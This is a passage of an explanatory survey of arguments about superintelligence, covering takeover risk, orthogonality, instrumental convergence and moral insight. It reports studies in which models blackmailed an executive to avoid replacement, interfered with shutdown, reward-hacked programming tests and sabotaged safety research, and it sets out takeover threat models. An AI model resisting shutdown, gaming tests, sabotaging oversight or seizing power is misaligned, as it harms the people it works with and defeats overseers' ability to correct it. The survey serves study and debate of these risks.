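A related objection is that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many competing groups that trade with and steal from one another, and coalitions would form against whoever was ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes this view but argues that a decisive advantage is still possible. Britain's head start in the Industrial Revolution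 lasted decades, and in that time it gained a great deal of power over other countries without any sudden jump in technology.

Military analysts also disagree about nuclear weapons, which let a weaker state deter a stronger one. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. AI might be able to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that these methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues answer that we may be like gorillas wondering how humans could beat them. But if we can't tell what a superintelligence could do, we also can't be confident that it could disarm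 a nuclear power.

A leader would also have to complete its plans before its rivals reacted. States have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become too strong. An obvious intelligence explosion in one country could prompt others to attack its data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war.

People could lose control even if no one gained a decisive advantage. A system that could shut down power grids might extract concessions from governments that could destroy it. A stronger machine would not necessarily take everything. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence might limit what it takes, because taking too much would leave people less able to produce things it could take later. In some circumstances, it would even pay in advance for goods it could steal. People might live tolerably under such an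 arrangement, but they would have no say in its terms.

### Power in the hands of a few people

A government or company that uses obedient machines could hold a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues argue that rival states, companies and parts of a government can restrain one another only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A court can restrain a president because officials obey the court and lawyers can find out what the government is doing. If one side had millions of superhuman strategists and the other a few hundred clerks, the formal rules might stay the same but have much less effect.

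Chan and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them to persuade particular decision-makers. In the longer run, automating the work of the state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, an obstacle that obedient machines would remove.

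This makes it harder to define success in controlling AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma: human-level AI with the wrong aims might take over, but AI that reliably did what its owners wanted would give them an unparalleled concentration of power, which probably no one could be trusted with. Power would be less concentrated if many groups had comparable systems, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI technology could help preserve checks on power.

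The rulers might not stay in charge for long, either. Tivy compares a person who uses superintelligent agents to control other superintelligent agents with a ruler who relies on mercenaries for basic security. Eventually the mercenaries realise they hold the decisive power. The comparison applies only if the machines have aims of their own that conflict with the ruler's, and perfectly aligned machines would not. But a ruler who was wrong about their alignment might already have dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have helped.

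### Knowledge and the means to act

Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that intelligence is usually not what limits power. He expresses an agent's competence, meaning its impact on the world, as

competence = IKC + KC + C

*I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, the set of actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the agent can achieve through new discoveries, the second what it can do by following known procedures, and the third the effects of authority alone. An autocrat of ordinary ability can do enormous harm because *C* is high.

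*C* appears in every term, so doubling it doubles competence. Intelligence (*I*) appears in only one term, so if *K* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.1, raising *I* from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 increases competence by only about 14%, from 0.175 to 0.2. Luuk concludes that governments should worry less about how intelligent AI systems are and more about what people let them know and do.

The calculation illustrates Luuk's view but doesn't prove it, since he chose the formula rather than deriving it from data. It also treats control as separate from intelligence, when the main worry is that a very intelligent system would use its intelligence to get more control. Luuk recognises this possibility and proposes ways to prevent it. For instance, banks can require two people to approve a large transfer, so that deceiving one is not enough. He admits that companies have a commercial incentive to remove such delays.

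Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries. More intelligent agents were better at choosing which idea to test next, but every agent needed the same time to carry out a test. Even an agent that chose perfectly took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. In the software case, requiring approval at ten points cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. These results mostly reflect the simulation's assumptions. For example, no agent could invent a quicker test, which a real superintelligence would presumably try to do.

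Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could infer a lot from little evidence, so it might need few experiments. Luuk replies that reasoning alone seldom settles questions about the physical world. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody detected it until 2012. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine invents an entirely new physical technology within days.

This defence is weaker against a machine that takes over things people have already built. Luuk accepts that software attacks can be fast, because the machine can test its ideas as fast as it can compute, and that safeguards fail if a system can get around them and act before anyone responds. If every complex system had a flaw that led to the most important controls, and a superintelligence could always find it, only alignment would protect us. Luuk doubts this, since the machine would also need enough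 information and access to exploit the flaw in time.

### How slowly new technology spreads

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and in a later guide to it, that a long chain of causes separates an increase in AI's abilities from any effect on society, and so delays that effect. They conclude that people have many opportunities to intervene, and that the speed of AI research matters less than it seems to. They call AI "normal" but not unimportant, and compare it to electricity.

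They divide the chain into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using them, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. In Narayanan's example, language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps. The last stage can be very slow. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

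Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to remove these delays, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A better algorithm cannot pass a law or retrain a hospital's staff. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and don't think greater capability automatically brings it. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish identifies this as their main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. Those who fear it expect the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China to speed up adoption.

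The argument is convincing for most of the economy, and it suggests that even a very capable AI would take years to change hospitals or farms. But it mainly concerns organisations that choose to adopt AI and follow the usual procedures. A system that broke into a computer network would not need anyone to adopt it. AI companies are also an exception because they have adopted their own tools very quickly, and a superintelligence would probably first appear in one of them.

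Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people at many important tasks. They consider chess unusual because huge amounts of calculation help so much. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially people working in teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but it does not refute it, because winning an argument is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests by, for example, betraying their employer.

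They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. They are probably too optimistic about this. Chan and colleagues report that using AI to oversee other AI reliably is still an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

### Physical and computational limits

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind even a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed for computation and problems that no computer can solve. It could not move matter instantly or measure anything perfectly. It would have to wait for many experiments on living things, economies and societies, because it could not simulate them precisely enough.

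Limits on prediction may offer people some protection. A plan to take over a country would depend on how thousands of people reacted, and small errors in predicting their reactions could add up. A superintelligence might do better to react quickly to events than to rely on a long, intricate plan.

Most of the other limits are too distant to protect anyone, since a machine could be far more capable than every human institution without coming near them. They also apply to people. Genewein and colleagues point out that we usually can't determine from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

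### Rival AI systems

If several AI systems were about equally powerful, they might prevent one another from taking control. A company could use one model to watch another, and a government could use its own systems to defend against foreign ones. These checks are more likely to work if progress is gradual and many developers stay close to the lead. They are less likely to work if most systems are copies of a few models, because the copies would tend to share the same flaws and might cooperate.

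Competition with ruthless rivals could also cause an AI system to lose the good aims it began with. Rendall and colleagues warn that states and AI systems that do not make power a priority may lose influence to those that do.

A balance between AI systems would not necessarily leave people in charge, either. In the 1880s the European powers were strong enough to stop any one of them from dominating Africa. At a conference in Berlin they agreed on rules for dividing the continent, without inviting any African kingdom. Rival superintelligences might make a similar bargain unless at least one of them depended on people's support or wanted people to have a say.

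## Why do some expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people?

A superintelligence would not have to hate people to destroy them. Builders clearing a site kill the crabgrass because it is growing where the foundations will go, and most have no feelings about it. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), uses this comparison to explain what a superintelligence might do to humanity. The same year, two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Instrumental Convergence*, describes the danger as "not malice, but indifference".

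Indifference requires less of a machine than malice does, because the machine only has to lack an aim concerning people. The argument that indifference is likely and deadly has three steps. First, a highly intelligent machine could have almost any aim. Second, most aims would give it reason to acquire resources and remove obstacles. Third, current training methods do not reliably produce the aims that developers intend, so a machine could end up with one that takes no account of people.

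All three steps assume that a superintelligence would have aims. These aims need not involve feelings, as with Good's homing missile. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that keeps steering the game towards a win whatever its opponent does. Long and difficult tasks require the same persistence, and customers will pay for it. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start because of a bug. It found a way to start the program and got the answer. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks it fair to ask why a machine could not manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting anything. AI companies are clearly building more persistent systems, but a system can persist at an assigned task without having a lasting aim of its own.

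### The orthogonality thesis

The first step in the argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible minds almost anywhere on it.

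Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the thesis is quite plausible, because planning how to count the grains of sand on a beach takes the same kind of skill as planning how to cure a disease. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

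Bostrom's thesis is compatible with the view, held by some philosophers, that a fully rational being would recognise what is right and act on it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine could likewise be very good at achieving its aims and lack whatever else full rationality involves.

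The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel mocked the leap from possible to likely. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics in principle allow your head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the works of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. AI systems are also not random picks from all possible minds, because people design and teach them.

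Bostrom also thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was a natural view in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing a goal in code. Developers now start by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it learns a great deal about human values before anyone gives it a task. According to *Will artificial superintelligence kill us?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore prefers to discuss a "practical" orthogonality thesis, about the values that this kind of training is likely to produce. The original thesis cannot predict those values, but it does show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee concern for people, since a machine could understand human values perfectly and not share them.

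### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk, he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to take other people's computers, because more computing power would improve its play.

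Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of goals:

- **Survival:** an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping the same goal:** if someone changes the goal, the agent will stop working towards the old one.
- **Better thinking:** an agent that reasons better and knows more makes better decisions.
- **Better technology:** it can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
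- **More resources:** matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for such means because it suggests a psychological urge, and points out that most people file a tax return without any drive to do so.

Bostrom also describes many exceptions. An agent might change its own goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not want more knowledge if it had reliable advisers. If resources were hard to obtain, or rivals of equal strength already held them, it might do better to settle for what it had. He expects unlimited acquisition mainly from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand with little effort. Instrumental convergence therefore depends partly on an agent's opportunities, and applies much less to a weak system than to a very strong one.

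### Thirty-two paperclips

The standard example of a harmless-looking machine goal with terrible results is making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom also considers the goal of making only 32, which ought to be much safer.

Suppose this machine's only goal is to maximize the probability of producing 32 good paperclips. It makes them within minutes. There is perhaps one chance in a thousand that it has miscounted or that one is faulty, so it checks. If each check cuts the chance of a mistake by nine-tenths, that chance falls to one in ten thousand, then one in a hundred thousand. The benefit of another check soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so the machine keeps checking because it has no other use for its time.

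Better sensors would make the machine's checks more reliable, and more computers would help it look for errors it had not thought of. Both need materials and electricity, which people are using for other things. People might also take a paperclip or switch the machine off before it had finished checking. If the machine could prevent this at no risk to its goal, it would slightly raise its probability of success. People lose their land, their power supply and eventually their lives because the machine's goal gives no weight to those losses, not because it wants to hurt anyone.

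The conclusion depends on the details of the goal. If the machine stopped once it was 99.9% sure it had made the paperclips, or if its goal penalised energy use, it would have no reason to go on checking. Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would last, because a machine could also become 99.9% sure by building a second machine that pursued the goal without limit. The first machine's goal would neither rule this out nor favour it, and checking the paperclips once more would take less effort. The example shows how a modest goal can lead to catastrophe if it is the machine's only goal and the machine can take resources freely, but not that anyone is likely to build a machine with a goal of that form.

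### Would a machine pursue everything useful to it?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The case depends on the strongest claim, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

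Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to wipe out all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in those countries. AI systems might also want some power, but not strongly enough to seek our extinction.

Both examples work only because the agent cares about others to some extent. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of values that an indifferent machine would not have. He is right that convergence by itself does not lead to catastrophe, but his example gives no reassurance about a machine without those values, so a lot depends on whether training can supply them.

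Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as the average value an agent could get from it across a wide range of goals. They proved that, in many environments, the best strategy for most goals leads to situations with more power. In a simplified case, a machine with random preferences must choose one of ten permanent states, one of which is being switched off. It would prefer being switched off to the other nine only one time in ten.

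Thorstad objects that this kind of counting leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose the designers add 90 harmless states in which the machine sits and counts sheep. The machine would now prefer one of those states 90% of the time. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make most machines safe by telling them about such states. If a clever machine would see that the 90 states are practically the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also weakens the original result about being switched off. Thorstad also points out that the theorem compares a machine's actual preferences with reshuffled versions of them, although the machine acts only on the actual ones.

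Gallow tested convergence with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asked whether some kinds of action would still be more likely than others. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, if the machine's only desire were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would make you wait longer. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

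The biases can also conflict. Taking control of a country might give a machine more choices later, but the attempt would leave a lot to chance. When a critic raised such a case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He invited critics to propose another way to assign probabilities to possible desires.

Even the bias towards keeping its goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it has neglected nothing before the change and no longer has the old goal afterwards. Giving up a goal may therefore not be irrational, but a machine that could foresee the change would still have a reason to prevent it. Goertzel thinks competition might favour AI systems that freely create successors very different from themselves, but nothing in that process would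 make the successors care about people.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends convergence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He agrees that convergence often predicts little, because we may be unable to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. But he argues that it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

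Whether a machine should be expected to gain from trying to take control depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose that the world could end up in any of ten ways and that a machine values each at a random number between 0 and 1. If it leaves things alone, it gets an outcome worth 0.5 on average. With complete control, it could pick the outcome it values most, worth about 0.91 on average. If an attempt to take control has a 90% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worth about 0.82, far more than leaving things alone. At a 40% chance, the attempt is worth only 0.36, and most such machines would do better not to try.

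Tarsney's defence implies that good behaviour from weak systems is limited evidence about very powerful ones, because the weak ones have never had a good chance of taking control. Tarsney's defence, Turner's theorem and Gallow's reply all assume that goals are chosen without favouring any outcome over another. Nobody builds AI that way, so the argument depends heavily on what training produces.

### How training could miss its target

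Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into code. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, score its outputs and use an algorithm to change the numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores depend on what the system does, so two different goals that would lead to the same behaviour throughout training would also lead to the same scores.

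Training can go wrong because the score rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. One learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce enough to be worth collecting. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal similar to the intended one, and the difference affected its behavior only in new conditions.

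MIRI considers the second kind of failure more fundamental, because choosing the perfect goal is useless if nobody can put it into the machine. Its main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition for most of human history, until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which would fail as the machine became more intelligent and gained new options.

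The analogy with evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It is weaker evidence about how far a trained AI system's goals would differ from the intended ones. Developers can, to a small extent, examine a system's motives and explain to it what they want, and natural selection had no equivalent of either. MIRI itself acknowledges that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. But developers also face a difficulty that did not arise in evolution, because a system that understands it is in training might behave well when this is useful at the time, without having the intended goal.

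Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes fail to give an AI system the intended goals, but he doubts that the errors will be large enough to threaten people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He expects large errors to become rarer as AI systems train on a wider range of situations. He notes that many of the standard examples of large errors come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

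MIRI responds to this kind of test by arguing that a system can answer ethics questions as its developers would like without having human values. Thorstad's conversation rules out a crude version of the worry, in which a superintelligence follows an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people meant. But we can't infer from it what the model would do if it were acting in the world and had something to gain.

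### Unintended goals in current models

Goertzel suggested in 2015 that researchers could study when less intelligent systems turn against their makers. Researchers have since done many such experiments on general-purpose language models, so the evidence no longer comes only from simple agents in simple environments.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity, while the original model gave almost none. When the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the effect did not appear.

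Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 without training a model on harmful answers. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same time. When asked to help with a piece of safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

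These experiments answer part of Thorstad's objection, because the models were large and had been trained on a huge range of human knowledge. In both, narrow training changed the model's behaviour far more widely than the task required. But neither model developed an alien goal like counting sand. GPT-4o's answers sounded more like a film villain's, presumably because it had learned from human stories about villains. The results support the claim that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't intend, but they provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people.

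Other experiments have examined self-preservation. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the test does show that models from different companies would harm someone to stay in operation, at least in a fictional scenario designed to encourage it.

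In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This looks like instrumental convergence, since a model can't solve maths problems once it is off. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour vanished in the models they tested once the instructions clearly said that shutdown took priority over the problems. Those models had apparently interfered because it was unclear which instruction mattered more, so their behaviour isn't evidence of a strong drive to stay on.

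Nobody can run the most relevant experiment, which would be to give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over. MIRI compares existing tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge how they would use great power in real life. The comparison is reasonable, but no test could count against the argument if only bad behaviour were treated as evidence. Good behaviour should count for something, especially when a model could gain a lot by behaving badly and seems to treat the situation as real. The experiments so far show that general-purpose models can develop unintended aims, and that these sometimes lead to harm. They do not show that such aims would survive further training or grow stronger as models became more capable.

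### The cost of sparing humanity

Even a superintelligence with strange aims might leave people alone if it gave up almost nothing by doing so. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy.

Yudkowsky replied to this argument in 2024 by comparing the machine to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to. In the same way, the machine would not spare Earth just because doing so took few of its resources, unless it cared at least slightly about something here.

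Some people hope that trade would give a superintelligence a reason not to be indifferent to people. Economists have long known that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while its neighbour takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, the first country needs 26 hours of work without trade and the second needs 50. If the first trades thirty buns for fifteen of the second's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

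The calculation assumes that the weaker country keeps its land and its workers. If the stronger one could take the land and produce more on it, it might gain more from conquest than from trade. People used horses for thousands of years, but many owners sent theirs to slaughter once cars and tractors could do the work more cheaply. Similarly, the earlier suggestion that a superintelligence might limit what it takes in order to keep people productive holds only while people can make something at least as efficiently as the machine could with the same land and energy.

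Critics of the comparison pointed out that Arnault does give money away. By one estimate he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky answered that rich people give to causes they have chosen, so people would have to be among the machine's causes. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks a superintelligence might well care about us a little. If it did, even very weak concern could be enough to save us, because sparing us would take so little of its resources. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a superintelligence wouldn't spare us merely because doing so is easy, but it doesn't show that the concern would be missing.

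Weak concern for people might not be enough to save them at first, because a new superintelligence would depend on Earth for nearly all of its resources. Sparing people would then mean building more slowly or limiting its waste heat, which could require giving up much more than one part in 2.2 billion of its resources. The machine might also care about the wrong thing, such as a distorted version of human happiness.

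A superintelligence would also give up less by sparing people's lives than by leaving them in charge. MIRI points out that people could threaten a superintelligence by building another one with different aims. A machine that cared only slightly about people could remove that threat by taking away their advanced computers and overruling any government that tried to replace them. People would still have the sunlight, but they would have no say over the future.

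## Why do others expect it to be benevolent?

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault leaves open whether a superintelligence would care about people. Some philosophers expect it would, because a mind that reasons better than anyone should also reason better about right and wrong. Many AI developers hope to train good values into it. Other people think cooperation would serve the machine's own interests, that humans and machines will merge, or that developers could build machines that care for people as parents care for their children. These views rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

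### The argument from moral insight

People who reason well about one subject often reason well about others, and these may include ethics. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes several versions of this argument before rejecting them. In one, from 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon start from the fact that people can ask whether their goals make sense. A superintelligence thinks better than people do, so it should be able to reflect on anything, including its own goals, and would recognise that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile.

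Müller and Cannon think the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. If it means only skill at achieving a given goal, a machine could have it and still pursue a foolish goal. But they argue that a machine would need a more general intelligence to escape human control, and that this would include the ability to reconsider its goals.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. He points to research on psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, an AI system that lost its sensitivity to moral considerations might also become worse at solving problems. Railton claims only that the two abilities might normally develop together, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

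Dung also reports an argument from history by Scott Aaronson, who says that few great scientists supported Nazi Germany and that most outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their jobs under Nazi laws, so they needed no special insight to see what was wrong with the regime. Also, two physicists with Nobel Prizes, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

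### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Even if intelligence brings moral knowledge, a machine might not act on it. The orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent ultimately wants. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might answer every moral question correctly and write the best papers on ethics. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would use that knowledge only to get more of them.

The same applies to the ability to reconsider goals. Suppose you want your football team to win. You can reconsider that goal, but if you gave it up, you might join the other side, which would make your team less likely to win. So the goal gives you a reason to keep it. A machine with a bad goal would usually have the same reason to keep its own.

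People sometimes change their deepest aims, for example after a religious conversion. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as breathing and eating, which they do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers override one of those drives for the sake of a principle. Dung's better answer is that training may fix an AI system's goals separately from its reasoning, even if the two are more closely connected in people.

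Dung's argument is also strongest for a machine with a single goal that has nothing to do with morality. A machine that cared even partly about doing right would have a reason to learn what is right, and greater intelligence would help it learn.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has examined a different route from intelligence to good behaviour. It combines three claims:

1. **Moral realism:** some moral claims are objectively true.
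2. **No moral scepticism:** it is possible to know which ones are true, so a superintelligence would know.
3. **Moral internalism:** anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Together, these seem to guarantee that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

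Dung thinks the argument misunderstands internalism. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor's statements about what one ought to do are not genuine moral judgements, because genuine ones come with motivation. In the same way, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

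If moral judgement requires the right motivation, intelligence alone does not guarantee moral judgement. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only those who are, for example, psychologically normal, which a superintelligence might not be.

Moral realists also have to accept that what is objectively right might be bad for us. Dung grants that a perfectly moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and thinks we probably ought not to resist in that case.

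Dung's evidence that goals and abilities are independent comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to maximise almost any score. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways nobody intended, such as moving in circles forever. However, Dung leaves open whether a system trained to maximise an arbitrary score could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If broad ability required certain goals, intelligence would limit which goals a machine could have.

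This leaves open how often intelligence and good motives would go together in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, lists several reasons why they might. One is that a machine may not be able to model social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. Another is that the vast majority of developers want their systems to be friendly to people, so if friendly AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, most AI will be friendly. In that case, the friendliness would come from the developers' skill and intentions, and machines would not need to discover morality for themselves.

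### Larger models and moral dilemmas

If intelligence brought moral insight, one might expect more capable models to make better moral choices. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models, the largest several thousand times the size of the smallest. The models had to say whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Most models answered 10,000 of these dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the age, number and social status of the people involved and whether they were crossing legally.

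Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor influenced each model's choices, then measured how far that pattern was from the pattern of human participants in an earlier experiment, who had made 40 million such decisions. Larger models were closer to people, by about 21% on average for each tenfold increase in size, so halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller ones.

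These results do not show that size itself makes models more moral. Takemoto mostly tested models already trained to follow instructions and converse, and the larger ones may have had better training of this kind. The measure also gives higher scores for agreeing with average opinion. In the original experiment, people tended to spare those of higher social status, so a model that ignored status would have scored as less similar to them. A machine with real moral insight might often disagree with the public, and would then score lower on this test.

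An earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found that some models had priorities opposite to people's, while others shared people's preferences but held them much more strongly. Even a model that chooses well in an imaginary car accident may choose badly when it has something to gain.

### Why clever machines seem trustworthy

Many people assume that a more intelligent machine would be morally better. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In several of them, participants read about either an AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the AI or the man was.

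The most informative studies defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They also distinguished moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. It is reasonable to expect greater intelligence to improve moral competence. But participants also expected it to improve moral motivation, and in one study they expected about twice as much improvement for the AI system as for Tom. They also trusted the AI system more when its intelligence increased, while an increase in Tom's intelligence made no clear difference to their trust in him.

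Myers and Everett asked participants directly what the increase in intelligence would change. Participants expected the AI system to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

The studies measured what people believe about machines, not whether those beliefs are true. They do give a reason to doubt the intuition that a superintelligence would be good, since people seem to form it even when they know only that a machine is effective. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. Someone who trusts AI because it is intelligent may be right about today's models for the wrong reason, and would be badly misled about a powerful model without such training.

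### Training good values

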